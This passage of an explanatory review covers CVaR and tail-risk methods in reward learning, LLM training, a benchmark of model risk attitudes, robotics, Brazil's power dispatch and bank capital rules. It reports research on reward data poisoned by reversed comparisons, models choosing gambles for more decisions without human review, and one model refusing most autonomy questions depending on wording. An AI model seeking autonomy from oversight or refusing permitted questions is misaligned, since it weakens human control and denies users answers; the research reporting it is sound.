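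A reward model can also be wrong because someone tampered with its training data. Ni and Lai, whose regret bound for reversed human comparisons appeared earlier, tested their method on a small simulated problem with two steps and nine possible controllers, not on a language model. At α = 0.2, an adversary could reverse 20 of 6,000 answers.

Their method gives less weight to comparisons of behaviour the learner still knows little about, because a false answer there can shift the estimated reward most. Across four kinds of attack, its total regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that weighted all answers equally. When the learner also had to estimate the transition probabilities, its regret was between 3,558 and 3,630, compared with 5,943 to 6,026 for the equally weighted version. Regret here measures only lost CVaR, not changes in average return.

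A learner that ignored tampering sometimes had lower regret than either method, but its error estimates became unreliable. With known transitions and 80 reversed answers, its range of plausible rewards failed to contain the true reward throughout training in all ten trials.

Down-weighting unfamiliar comparisons can make a system less safe, because an honest warning about a rare kind of harm also gets less weight. Ni and Lai's learner also handles uncertainty about the reward in the opposite way from BROIL, planning optimistically with the most favourable reward function consistent with the data. BROIL would be the more natural choice for a system already in use. A similar approach for language models would train several reward models and take CVaR over them as well as over responses. This would help where the reward models disagree, but not where they all make the same error.

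### Tail objectives for harder questions

Mathematics and programming avoid much of this problem because a program can check whether an answer is right. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tail objective in these areas to improve reasoning rather than safety. A common training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

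RiskPO instead groups answers to five questions into a bundle and counts how many are right. It gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of bundles, ordinary weight to the next 60 per cent, and none to the top 20 per cent. With ω for the extra weight, the objective is

0.2ω · CVaR(bundle score; 0.2) + 0.8 · CVaR(bundle score; 0.8)

This is a spectral risk measure, apart from a constant factor. Bundling matters because a single answer scores either 0 or 1, so a tail of single answers may contain only zeros, as in the guarded maze. In Ren and colleagues' tests on two easier mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 68.25 per cent with bundles of five and 65.80 per cent without bundling.

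The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. DAPO in the table is an improved version of GRPO:

| Method | Average accuracy, six hard benchmarks | Average accuracy, two easier benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.41 | 66.55 |
| DAPO | 43.87 | 67.75 |
| RiskPO | 46.65 | 68.25 |

During training, RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same mean reward, but RiskPO did better in the lower tail. The accuracies in the table are averages, so the tail objective also improved average performance on new problems. Ren and colleagues attribute this to exploration, saying that GRPO soon settles on a narrow set of answers while RiskPO continues to produce varied ones. A version that favoured the highest-scoring bundles learned faster at first but then fell behind.

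RiskPO's lead over DAPO is less certain than the averages suggest. About 60 per cent of it comes from two competition exams with 30 problems each, on which RiskPO solved three more problems in total. Its lead over GRPO is larger. The comparisons show that focusing on the tail need not lower the average when the reward is reliable and the tail consists of questions the model can still learn to answer, but neither measures harmful outputs.

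### The risk attitudes models already show

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) uses choices between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble to test whether language models are already cautious without such training. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount varies from 5 to 15 tokens. The point at which a model switches to the sure amount gives its certainty equivalent, which is about 9.5 rather than 10 for a risk-neutral model because the amounts are whole numbers.

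OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and about 9.5 for GPT-5.6. Most of the other 2026 models were also close to neutral. They often calculated the expected value from the stated numbers and ignored the rest of the scenario. Older models could usually do the same calculation, but their answers more often followed the context instead.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. Its certainty equivalent was 9.10 when the tokens were for itself and 7.98 when they were for a human. Even the lower figure corresponds to a CVaR level of about α = 0.85, far milder than the levels designers use for safety. Opus 5 was also strongly risk averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios.

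One of those scenarios offered an AI system either a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or an even gamble between 80 and 10. Opus 5 took the guarantee and argued that oversight catches its errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were offered a guaranteed 34 and took the gamble because it averaged 45. Opus 5's answer may reflect low regard for autonomy more than aversion to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues note that their method does not separate the two.

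Its successor, Opus 5.5, was left out of the main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused 89 per cent of the autonomy questions when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first, so the refusals seem to depend more on wording than on risk.

A fixed CVaR level also does not fit the models' responses to larger stakes, because it implies the same proportional discount for a gamble over $10 and one over $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 discounted the smaller gamble by about 5 per cent and the larger one by about 15 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not discount the smaller gamble and discounted the larger one by about 8 per cent.

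All of these choices were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that they may not predict what a model does as an agent. They also used only even gambles, so their results cannot show how a model treats rare catastrophes. The CVaR of an even gamble is its lower payoff for every α up to 0.5, so agents with α = 0.5 and α = 0.01 would make the same choices throughout the test. They would differ on Policy A, with its rare crash, which the first agent values at 4 and the second at −50.

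## Evidence from robots, power dispatch and bank capital rules

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and from gambles without real consequences, but researchers have also tried CVaR on physical robots. In 2021, Fan and colleagues described STEP, a navigation system that maps rough ground, estimates the map's uncertainty and uses CVaR to judge how bad each stretch could be. They ran it on wheeled and legged robots in an abandoned subway and an underground lava tube. These tests showed that a robot can calculate tail risk fast enough to use it for steering.

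In 2021, Choudhry and colleagues applied CVaR to the risk that a drone's battery runs out mid-flight. Before take-off, their program simulates the planned flight many times, using an energy model learned from real flights, and averages the worst results. On test flights, the model predicted power use 29 per cent better than an earlier method, but this result does not show whether the program prevents crashes. In 2024, Schneider and colleagues trained a controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal with a single adjustable risk parameter. Adjusting it changed how cautiously the robot walked, both in simulation and on the real machine.

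A few dozen runs of a real robot are too few to estimate the rate of rare failures. After 30 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Suppose an ordinary planner fails in 5 per cent of runs and a cautious one in 1 per cent. With 30 runs each, the ordinary planner has a 21 per cent chance of no failures, and the cautious one has a 26 per cent chance of at least one. Telling them apart reliably takes nearly 300 runs each. An estimate of CVaR at α = 0.05 from 30 runs depends on only the worst one and a half runs.

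### Water now or fuel now

Since September 2013, the official model that guides Brazil's power plants has applied nested CVaR, in which each month's risk calculation builds on the next month's.

The grid operator decides how much electricity to generate from stored water and how much from fuel. Water is free, but the operator can use it only once. If the operator drains the reservoirs and the rains fail, it has to run the most expensive thermal plants or cut off customers. If it burns fuel and the rains come, the reservoirs may overflow, and the fuel will have been wasted. A planning model called NEWAVE simulates up to five years in monthly steps and calculates the value of a unit of stored water, which is the future cost it would avoid. Thermal plants run when their fuel costs less than that. The same calculation feeds into the short-term market price, so a more risk-averse model also raises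 electricity prices.

At each step, the model minimises a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR of future cost, with weight λ on CVaR. Officials write the setting as a pair of percentages, so (15,40) means α = 0.15 and λ = 0.4.

Suppose a megawatt-hour of water would save R$300 (reais) of fuel if used today. If kept until next month, it would save R$1,000 if the month is very dry, which has a 15 per cent chance, and R$100 otherwise. The stored water is worth R$235 on average, so an operator who minimises expected cost uses it now. Under (15,40), the dry outcome is weighted at 0.6 + 0.4/0.15 = 3.27 times its probability and the other outcome at 0.6 times its probability. This raises the value of the stored water to R$541, so the operator keeps it and burns fuel today.

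The weights multiply from month to month. Three months in a row that each fall in the worst 15 per cent have a probability of about 0.34 per cent, but the model weights them as if it were nearly 12 per cent. CPAMP's *Desenvolvimento, implementação e testes de validação das metodologias para internalização de mecanismos* (2013), the report in which a government commission recommended CVaR, warned that α does not have its usual meaning over several steps, but both of its worked figures are wrong. It gives the combined level for four steps with α = 0.25 as about 1.6 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.4 per cent. It also says that 5 per cent protection over 60 steps needs α = 0.975 at each step, but the correct value is about 0.951.

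Journalists have had more trouble interpreting the (15,40) setting. TNOnline's *Entidades de energia alertam para custo de R$ 5,4 bi* (2026) wrongly described it as a 40 per cent chance of a water shortage, which supports the complaint that nested risk measures are hard to interpret.

### A price on shortages as well

The model also puts a price on failing to supply electricity. According to Exame's *Quanto custa um apagão?* (2026), the official figure for 2026 is R$8,291 per megawatt-hour, about 24 times what distributors pay on average for regulated supply. The column says that this price and CVaR both affect the same decision. A shortage that arises only in the worst 15 per cent of next month's branches is weighted 3.27 times, as if it cost about R$27,000 per megawatt-hour. A shortage that arises only after two such months in a row is treated as if it cost about R$88,000.

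A defender of expected value would say that using both a shortage price and CVaR penalises the same harm twice. But the shortage price matters only when customers are cut off in the model, whereas CVaR also gives more weight to dry years in which supply continues at great expense. Whether those years deserve extra weight depends on attitudes to risk, and setting an official price for blackouts does not settle it.

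### From a reservoir curve to CVaR

Brazil's power dispatch was already risk-averse before the country adopted CVaR. After electricity rationing in 2001, Brazil introduced a "risk-aversion curve" of minimum reservoir levels, with a penalty for falling below it. The curve proved too weak a signal, so from the end of 2007 the Electricity Sector Monitoring Committee (CMSE) could order thermal plants to run even when they were too expensive according to the dispatch model. These orders did not directly affect the market price, but they filled the reservoirs, which lowered later prices. CPAMP feared a vicious circle, because fuller reservoirs could also lead the model to schedule even less thermal generation.

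In 2013 the government therefore asked for risk aversion to be built into the model itself. About 60 specialists compared CVaR with a more elaborate version of the reservoir curve. They simulated wet and dry starting conditions and measured how much each option raised expected fuel costs and reduced expected shortage costs. Some settings increased both. The pair (50,25) gave the best trade-off in most of the tests, although the reservoir curve did better in the test that calculates how much energy plants may sell. (50,25) also produced the fewest extreme marginal costs among the leading options.

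CPAMP thus chose its CVaR setting partly by comparing averages. In the model, a risk-neutral policy that is solved exactly has the lowest possible expected total of fuel and shortage costs. Accepting a higher expected total to reduce shortages means treating them as worse than their official price implies.

### Five settings in twelve years

The technical committee that reviews the setting lists each change to it alongside changes to the models (CT PMO/PLD, 2026). The fourth column below applies the weights to the example's megawatt-hour of water, which is worth saving if its value is above R$300.

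| In force from | Setting | Weight on worst branches / others | Value of stored water | Changes in the same month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | (50,25) | 1.25 / 0.75 | R$269 | CVaR introduced |
| May 2017 | (50,40) | 1.40 / 0.60 | R$289 | None listed |
| January 2020 | (50,35) | 1.35 / 0.65 | R$282 | Minimum-reservoir rule, resampled scenarios |
| January 2023 | (25,35) | 2.05 / 0.65 | R$377 | New model of river inflows |
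| January 2025 | (15,40) | 3.27 / 0.60 | R$541 | Hydroelectric plants modelled one by one |

Officials do not regard the last change in the table as an increase in caution, although the settings alone suggest that Brazil has become much more cautious since 2020. In CMSE's *Ata da 319ª Reunião (Ordinária)* (2026), the minutes of its June 2026 meeting, the committee treats (15,40) in the new model as equivalent to (25,35) in the older one, which groups hydroelectric plants into large imaginary reservoirs. Long-term planners still use the older model with (25,35). The meaning of α and λ therefore depends on the model they are used in, which weakens the argument that α is easier for a regulator to specify than a penalty.

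The effects of α and λ are also hard to separate in practice. The technical committee tried α at 15, 20 and 25 per cent and found that for each value, some λ gave much the same fuel use and storage. In one dry-season test, the (α, λ) settings (25,45), (20,40) and (15,40) all had fuel costs close to those of the current setting. But these settings weight rare catastrophes differently. A catastrophe confined to the worst 5 per cent of branches gets 3.27 times its weight in a plain average under (15,40) and 2.35 times under (25,45).

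The minimum-reservoir rule has been used alongside CVaR since 2020. It sets a storage floor for each group of reservoirs, such as 20 per cent of capacity in the Southeast and 30 per cent in the South. The model can let storage fall below a floor, but this incurs a penalty equal to the running cost of the most expensive thermal plant. The penalty applies only to the largest violation in a chosen month, usually November, at the end of the dry season. While CVaR acts on costs, the floors keep enough water in each river for the operator to control the chain of dams.

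### The 2026 review

CMSE decides the risk-aversion setting each year. The evidence for the 2027 setting came from a calibration study, CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2025). The cover date must be a mistake, since the study uses data from January 2026. It simulates the year 2026 with α = 0.15 and five values of λ, from 0.30 to 0.50. Its four scenarios are all dry, combining river inflows of 60 or 80 per cent of their long-term average with reservoirs that start at the low levels of January 2021 or the much higher levels of January 2025.

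The study mainly compares each setting with a reference curve, which shows how much thermal generation the country needs at each reservoir level to get safely through a dry season. For each setting, the technical committee divided the model's thermal generation by the amount on the curve and averaged the result over the four scenarios. The least cautious setting to reach 100 per cent was (15,35). The current setting, (15,40), reached about 106 per cent.

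An average is a strange way to judge a safety setting, because burning fuel unnecessarily while reservoirs are full raises the score and can offset a deficit when they are low. The energy trader Comerc Energia (2026) points out that no setting met the curve in the harshest scenario, so the 106 per cent must include a surplus from elsewhere.

The instructions also strongly influenced the result. In December 2025, CMSE told the technical committee to maintain the current perception of risk. The current case already used (15,40), and the study found that, of the five settings, (15,40) came closest to it.

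A second set of simulations leaves out the emergency orders that CMSE might give. By subtracting the results for (15,40) from those for (15,30), one can see what the less cautious setting would change:

| Inflows, starting reservoirs | Thermal generation (average MW) | Water in storage (percentage points) | Marginal cost, Southeast (R$/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, good | −254 | −0.3 | −31 |
| 60%, good | −1,759 | −3.9 | −121 |
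| 80%, low | −848 | −2.6 | −62 |
| 60%, low | −391 | −2.4 | −28 |
| Average | −813 | −2.3 | −60 |

The setting matters most when a severe drought begins with well-filled reservoirs, because the operator still has water to save. In the last scenario, the operator has little choice left.

Weather affects consumers' bills more than the choice of setting does. Under (15,40), the study's estimate of the costs passed through to bills during the year ranges from R$15.5 billion in the mildest scenario to R$63.5 billion in the harshest. Within a single scenario, the most and least cautious settings differ by R$4.6 billion to R$16.8 billion. The technical committee advises caution about the absolute figures because it simplified the tariff rules and used one imaginary distributor for the whole country.

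### Twenty-nine submissions against eleven

The technical committee received 45 valid submissions on the study. Of these, 29 favoured (15,30), 11 favoured (15,40), four favoured (15,35) and one favoured (15,25).

Supporters of (15,30) argued that it comes closer to 100 per cent on the reference curve without exceeding it, and that it saves fuel. *CMSE decides today the future of CVaR and mobilizes the electricity sector* (Sil, 2026) reports a manifesto by seven associations of consumers, traders and generators, who estimated that keeping (15,40) would cost about R$3 billion extra for only 0.4 percentage points more water in storage. A month earlier, TNOnline had reported their estimate as R$5.4 billion, on top of R$51.6 billion of thermal generation in an extreme drought. The R$3 billion and R$5.4 billion estimates may refer to different scenarios.

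The storage figure looks low compared with the table above, where the gain from (15,40) averages 2.3 points and falls below half a point only in the mildest scenario. Emergency orders could explain some of the difference. If CMSE issues them whenever reservoirs run low, they make up for part of the water that a less cautious model would have used, so year-end storage differs less between the two settings. Consumers still pay for the fuel these orders require, but through a separate charge.

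Comerc Energia regards half of the scenarios as tests against something that has never happened, because inflows for the whole country have not been as low as 60 per cent of the average in any year since 1931. The worst year was 2021, at 73 per cent, and only nine years fell below 80 per cent. Miguel (2025) had made a similar complaint about the previous year's study, comparing its use of 2021 reservoir levels to setting interest rates by the highest inflation in recent history.

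Such a drought is still possible even though none occurred in 94 years. If years were independent and the climate stable, its annual probability could be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and a tail measure is meant to account for such chances. But Comerc is right that the study gives an unprecedented drought the same weight as one that has happened several times. Nobody has said how likely the four scenarios are, so their average is neither an expected value nor a CVaR.

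Comerc also says that NEWAVE does not converge, meaning that it stops before its answers settle. The study stopped every run after 50 iterations, and some of its results look unsettled. A more cautious setting should store more water and have a higher marginal cost, yet (15,40) stores slightly less water than (15,35) in the mildest scenario and has a lower marginal cost in the Southeast in the harshest. On one simulated day in January 2026, (15,40) and (15,50) used 3,000 to 5,000 megawatts more thermal power than the other settings, including (15,45), which lies between them. Differences between neighbouring settings may therefore be partly numerical noise. Comerc is an energy trader with a commercial interest in the outcome, but readers can check this objection against the official tables.

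The defenders of (15,40) wanted a margin above the curve. They argued that the setting had reflected water scarcity well during 2025, that investors need stable rules, and that official simulations of the coming months are known to be optimistic. Critics complained that risk aversion had made prices volatile and forced wind and solar plants to shut down. CT PMO/PLD replied that the simulations showed no direct link between risk aversion and monthly volatility, and that grid limits caused the shutdowns.

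### New power plants and the June decision

CMSE was due to decide in May 2026, but it postponed the choice so that the technical committee could add the plants contracted in a capacity auction in March. In the simulations, the model saved less water once these plants were added, because more backup would be available later. In the scenario with a severe drought and good starting reservoir levels, it generated 1.7 gigawatts less fuel-based power on average, saved R$9.3 billion in fuel and left storage 7.4 percentage points lower. The emptier reservoirs offset some of the security the plants had added, which weakens the case for responding to the new plants with less caution.

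Over the four scenarios, the current setting's score on the reference curve fell by about 10 percentage points, from roughly 106 to 96 per cent. This weakened the case for (15,30) on the study's own test. Supporters of (15,30) could answer that the curve predates the auction, and that a country with more thermal plants can safely operate with lower reservoirs.

On 10 June, CMSE kept (15,40) for 2027 and slightly lowered two of the reservoir floors. Its main argument was that the charges for running plants outside the model's order of cost had fallen sharply in recent years, so the model now matched actual operation more closely. This is a benefit because prices then reflect the fuel that the country burns. But it does not show that the level of caution is right, since a model that is far too cautious would also leave CMSE with no need to order extra plants to run.

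In *FIEMG alerta para risco de aumento expressivo na conta de energia* (2026), the federation of industries of Minas Gerais warned that electricity costs could rise by up to 20 per cent in 2027 because of the combined effect of the CVaR setting, the auction contracts and a strong El Niño. CMSE's forecasters had put the chance of an El Niño in the second half of 2026 at 98 per cent.

### No risk-neutral Brazil to compare with

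The historical record offers an apparent test. In 2021, under (50,35), reservoirs fell so low that the operator had to run thermal plants intensively, and the power sector took out emergency loans worth billions of reais. Acende Brasil (2026), a research institute, ranks the inflows of 2024–2025 as the tenth worst in 93 years. Yet *CMSE mantém parâmetros de aversão a risco para preços de energia elétrica* (Samora and Fucuchima, 2025) reports that storage was still above 65 per cent in July 2025, which the energy ministry took as proof of a robust strategy.

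The comparison cannot isolate the effect of CVaR. The drought of 2021 was worse, the reservoirs started from different levels, and the models of rivers and dams differed between the two periods. Four of the five settings were introduced alongside another change to the rules or the models, and CMSE could override all of them. Another change is due in January 2027, when the new decision takes effect. CMSE (2026) has approved new input data that lower the model's estimates of operating costs.

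The absence of rationing since CVaR was introduced is also weak evidence. If a risk-neutral policy carried a 5 per cent chance of rationing each year, it would still have about an even chance of going 13 years without any. Some of CPAMP's simulations did compare the shortlisted options with having no risk mechanism. In those comparisons, every option greatly reduced the risk of a shortage and raised marginal costs in the early years. These results depend on the model's representation of Brazilian rivers, which may be too favourable.

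In 2024, Brigatto, Street and colleagues found that official inflow forecasts for the Southeast and the Northeast had persistently exceeded actual inflows. This makes it harder to interpret α and λ as an attitude to risk. If the very dry month in the earlier example has a true probability of 30 per cent, rather than the forecast 15, the stored water is worth R$370 on average, and an operator with no aversion to risk should save it. Under the optimistic forecast, the average is only R$235, so that operator would wrongly use the water now, whereas an operator using (15,40) would save it. Some of Brazil's apparent caution may therefore be compensating for a forecasting error. Better forecasts would correct the error more precisely, but they would also make dispatch under (15,40) more cautious than it is now unless CMSE chose less cautious parameters at the same time.

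### Expected shortfall in bank capital rules

The best-known official use of CVaR is in bank regulation, where it is called expected shortfall. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace VaR at 99 per cent with expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent (α = 0.025) for banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold against trading losses. For normally distributed losses the two measures are almost equal, with VaR at about 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at about 2.34. They differ when there are rare large losses, because VaR can miss them.

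The standard binds banks only once their country adopts it. Japan and Canada put it into force in 2024. In 2025, the European Union postponed its version until January 2027. Supervisors still check banks' models by counting how often losses exceed VaR, partly because expected shortfall on its own is not elicitable.

The Basel rule provides little evidence about sequential control. It measures the loss on a given portfolio over a set period of at least ten days, with longer periods for assets that are hard to sell. It does not model what the bank would do as losses arrived, so the choice between static and nested CVaR does not arise. A bank that recalculated the figure every day with the same α and traded to keep it low would act like the fixed CVaR agent, which can abandon its own plans.
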